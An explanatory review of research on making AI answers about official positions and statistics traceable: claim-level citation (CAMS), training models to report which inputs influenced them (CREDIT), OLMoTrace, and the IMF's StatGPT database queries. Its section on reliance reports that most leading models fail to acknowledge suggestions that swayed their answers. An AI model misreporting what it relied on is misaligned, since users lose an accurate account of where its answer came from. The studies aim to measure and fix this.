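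A model first splits each document into single claims and copies the words that support each one. An ordinary program then searches the document for those words and records their position. If it can't find a close enough match, it discards the claim. Next, the system groups claims that mean the same thing across different documents and marks pairs that contradict each other. It selects the most important groups, and a model rewrites them as a summary in which every sentence ends with the identifiers of the groups it used. Finally, another model checks each sentence against the quoted words. If a sentence fails, the system tries to repair it up to twice and drops it if it still fails.

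Guan's example is a set of news stories about a drug recall. Three stories reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, and CAMS combined these reports into one claim with three sources. The stories gave different causes for the contamination. The company said the impurity came from an outside solvent supplier, while FDA investigators had traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. CAMS marked these claims as contradictory.

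An ordinary model summary of the same stories described "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier" and never mentioned the plant in Ohio. It dropped the words "the company said" and left out the regulator's finding, so the company's defence read like an established fact. Its citation pointed to three paragraphs of one story, which did not contain the medical advice in the summary.

Guan compared CAMS with an ordinary model that cites passages and with an earlier method, Attribute First, which selects exact source text before writing. Three annotators checked 255 claims from each system, and two others looked for conflicts in 245 sets of news stories.

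| Measure | Ordinary summary | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims fully supported by the cited text (%) | 68 | 82 | 89 |
| Average time to check a claim (seconds) | 31 | 14 | 9 |
| Conflicts between sources that the summary reported (%) | 18 | 22 | 61 |
| Time to produce a summary (seconds) | 10 | 28 | 75 |

CAMS costs about eight times as much to run as an ordinary summary. It takes 65 seconds longer but saves a reader 22 seconds on each claim they check, so it saves time overall after about three claims. Most of the time saved comes from citing a short phrase instead of a whole passage, which Attribute First also does.

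According to Guan, the method guarantees that every sentence leads to a real piece of source text, however badly the models perform, because a stored table makes the connection. It makes it more likely, but not certain, that the text supports the sentence. The annotators found that 11% of CAMS's claims lacked full support, and when CAMS reported a conflict, it attributed each side to the right source only 73% of the time.

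Grouping claims is the riskiest step for official positions. A system could group JECFA's "no reason" and "no sufficient reason" to change the aspartame limit as the same claim, then write the firmer version and cite the weaker one. When Guan removed the check that two claims imply each other, the share of correct pairings fell from 90% to 71%. The tests used only English-language news, and the method does not record whether a source is still in force.

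### Models that report what they relied on

CAMS links a sentence to text that should support it. Citation faithfulness instead concerns whether a model's answer depended on a document. In *Did the Model Use That?*, published in October 2026, Zhou, Sang and colleagues measured this by removing the document.

The researchers asked a model a question together with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. They then asked the same question four times without that information. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave a different answer with it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the repeats. They excluded cases where the model gave the suggested answer in exactly two repeats.

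The model also had to end each answer with a line naming what it had relied on, or "none". An omission is a failure to name influential information. A false attribution is naming information that was not influential. The overall score, balanced accuracy, is

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) ÷ 2.

A model that always names the information, or never does, scores 0.5.

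Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them acknowledged only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% but also credited 65% of the suggestions that had no effect, so its score was 1 − (0.29 + 0.65) ÷ 2 = 0.53.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on their own answers, changing only the last line to match the result of the removal test. They call this method CREDIT.

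| Model | Balanced accuracy, before → after | Omissions (%) | False attributions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100 → 14 | 1 → 14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19 → 6 | 21 → 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66 → 7 | 14 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56 → 19 | 19 → 12 |

A simple rule could do well on this test by crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it. The harder cases are those where the answer agrees and the model must identify whether it would have given the same answer without the suggestion. On these, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77. When a copy of the same model was trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, the acknowledgment rarely reached the final answer, so the score for final answers stayed at 0.50.

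The gains carried over only partly to new situations. With longer passages arguing for a wrong answer, which are closer to what a retrieval system supplies, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, its score reached 0.75. Performance barely improved when the notes were in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. The questions were mostly trivia with short answers, far simpler than a question about what a court held.

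For official positions, the reliance line would be most useful beside an ordinary citation. Suppose a model gives JECFA's limit with the committee's summary in its input, but would have given the same figure without it. The correct reliance line is "none", even though the summary supports the figure. The reader then knows that the figure may have come from the model's memory, although the model may not have ignored the summary, since a text that only reinforces an answer also counts as non-influential. If an outdated guideline changed the model's answer, a perfect reliance line would name that guideline. The answer would still be wrong, but the reader would know which document to check.

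### Tracing an answer to the training text

When a model answers from memory, there is no document to remove, so researchers can instead search the training text for the words of the answer. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released OLMoTrace, which does this for the institute's OLMo models. It highlights strings of words in an answer that also appear in the training text and lists documents that contain them.

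A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from a document, but not that it did. A hypothetical search for JECFA's limit might return the committee's summary, dozens of newspaper reports and a page from a sweetener manufacturer. Removing any one of them from the training text would probably leave the model's answer unchanged. To establish a cause, researchers would have to retrain the model without some of the text, as Pythia's developers in effect did. The absence of a match also proves little, because a model can paraphrase.

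The matching documents may not identify the author either, as Waight and colleagues found with copies of Chinese state news. Tracing is probably more useful for comparing versions of a rule. If a search finds far more copies of a replaced rule than of the current one, that would help explain an outdated answer. But tracing works only for models whose training text can be searched.

### Asking ChatGPT for official figures

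Many of these problems can be avoided with numbers, since a statistical agency stores each one in a database. *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tests how well a general chatbot retrieves such numbers and describes an alternative.

The economics blog Conversable Economist reports that researchers asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth rates from 2018 to 2025 in the G7, a group of seven large economies, using the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. They entered the same request 25 times under three conditions.

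| Condition | Requests | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated in one conversation | 10 | 34 |
| A new conversation each time | 10 | 17 |
| Repeated in one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14 |

The percentages presumably refer to individual figures, because 34% of ten requests is not a whole number. Each complete table has 7 × 8 = 56 figures, so ten tables would have 560.

The result with the publication loaded is surprising because giving GPT-4 the current hepatitis guidelines had greatly improved its answers. Finding dozens of cells in the tables of a long report may be harder than applying a written recommendation, but five requests are too few to establish the cause. Some of the wrong figures may also have been correct in an earlier issue, since the IMF revises its estimates at least twice a year.

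Errors of this kind are hard to notice. Tebrake's May 2025 presentation, *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, showed a chatbot's debt figure of 117.1. The October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* gave 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, so the chatbot's number matched neither but looked reasonable for either. In a small British trial, chatbots also gave plausible answers to a question about UK statistics, but few were right, according to MRS's *Inaccuracies of generative AI based search tools for extracting data*.

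As a short-term remedy, Tebrake and colleagues suggest a series of prompts that leads the chatbot from the general subject to a particular dataset and then to its figures. Their main proposal is StatGPT, in which the language model turns the user's request into a structured query and sends it to an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. The agency's database then returns the figures, so the model never writes them.

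### Can a query be exact every time?

According to the paper's abstract, StatGPT gives users "the exact published figures, every time". This is the authors' claim and not necessarily the IMF's.

Once a query identifies a series, a country and a year, the database returns the stored value, so the model has no opportunity to invent one. But the model still has to choose the series. Someone who asks about "inflation" in the United States could mean the consumer price index, a chained version of it, or the price index for personal consumption, among others. A query for any of these returns an exact published figure, but it may not be the one the user wanted. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* warns that such a system can return the wrong series, unit or period when the data are poorly described.

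*Supporting users in seeking data on the ECB Data Portal* (Petracca, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot for the European Central Bank's statistics and tests it on 525 queries. In 104 cases, the chatbot gave an answer that did not include the correct data. For queries that had an answer in the data, it ranked the right dataset first 82% of the time, but the right series first only 55% of the time and among its top five 79% of the time. Whenever it found the right series, it also selected the right dates.

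Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office, has over a thousand tables in English alone, and many use codes that mean nothing without a key. In its table on school sizes, for example, A041907 stands for schools with 101 to 201 pupils. Definitions may also differ between tables, with one counting biomass as green energy and another excluding it. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes et al., 2026) tested four models on about 600 questions in English and Dutch. Even when given the right tables, the best model, GPT-6 Sol, selected exactly the right data for only 70% of the questions.

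By the strictest measure in that study, no model answered more than 12% of the questions correctly, but this figure understates their accuracy. In 17% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and language, the query returned exactly the right values and failed only because its columns differed from the expected ones.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the claim of exactness. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, three times under each of four conditions. An answer counted as correct only if its data, values, unit and form were all right. A silent error occurs when a program runs normally but returns a wrong answer.

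| What the model received | Programs that ran (%) | Correct answers (%) | Silent errors among programs that ran (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the name of the dataset | 79 | 28 | 65 |
| The same, plus a description of the dataset's codes and units | 77 | 51 | 33 |
| The description, and up to three attempts with error messages | 100 | 77 | 23 |
| The description, and up to three attempts without error messages | 97 | 77 | 21 |

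Describing the codes reduced the number of queries that selected the wrong data from 39 to 4 out of 90. Letting the model try again also helped, but telling it what had gone wrong did not produce any more correct answers. An error message shows that a program crashed, but it doesn't show that the program used total population when the question called for the labour force.

Even under the best conditions, about one in five of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer. Some errors were in the form of the result, which a user might notice, but others were in the unit. Necula also found that unclear output instructions had made the model look much worse in an earlier run, by 23 percentage points in the third condition.

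These studies tested other systems, so they do not give an error rate for StatGPT. But they show that exact retrieval does not guarantee a correct answer. Users are more likely to catch a mistake if the system displays the series' full name, unit and date beside the figure. The ECB chatbot does this and also lists other series the user might have meant.

The date matters because agencies revise their figures. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, warned in July 2026 that chatbots can drop a statistic's reference period or a footnote about a revision, and that a discontinued series can continue to circulate as if it were current. A direct query avoids old copies on other websites, but it depends on the agency keeping the interface running. According to Modeling Markets' *Announcing imfapi*, software that relied on the IMF's old interface suddenly stopped working when the IMF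 introduced a new one, though users could at least see the failure.

### An equivalent for prose

Statistical offices have a head start because many already share SDMX, a standard for exchanging data. One of the people behind the British trial told Research Live that the UK's Office for National Statistics offers SDMX interfaces that a tool like StatGPT could use (*Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*).

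Some publishers of official texts have interfaces too. The US Federal Register, which publishes federal rules and notices, has a public API, and the EU's Publications Office lets programs query its records of EU law. These services return documents and details such as their titles and dates, so a model still has to read the document and work out what the institution decided.

A closer equivalent of StatGPT would store each position as a record. For aspartame, JECFA's record would list the committee, the type of document, the meeting that set the limit and the one that reaffirmed it. It would also show whether the limit is still in force and when someone last confirmed this. The record would include the committee's exact wording, with its conditions, so that the system could quote it instead of paraphrasing. Libraries and publishers already keep identifiers and amendment records that could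 fill several of these fields.

The hardest field to fill is the position itself. When an agency publishes a text, it can mark the sentence that sets a limit. A court would have to decide which sentences of a judgment are its holding, and lawyers often argue about that for years. If the court's staff wrote a short statement of the holding for the database, the statement would be the staff's and not the court's, as with the ICJ Registry's handbook.

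Selecting the right record could also fail in the same way as selecting the right series. Someone who asks for "WHO's position on aspartame" might receive IARC's classification or JECFA's limit. Both records would be genuine, current and exact, but IARC's classification could alarm the reader if it appeared alone, while JECFA's limit alone could leave out the possible hazard. The system would do better to return both and name the two bodies, or to ask which question the person has in mind. A test could follow Necula's design, with questions that deliberately leave the body unclear, and count how often the system returns one record without mentioning the other.
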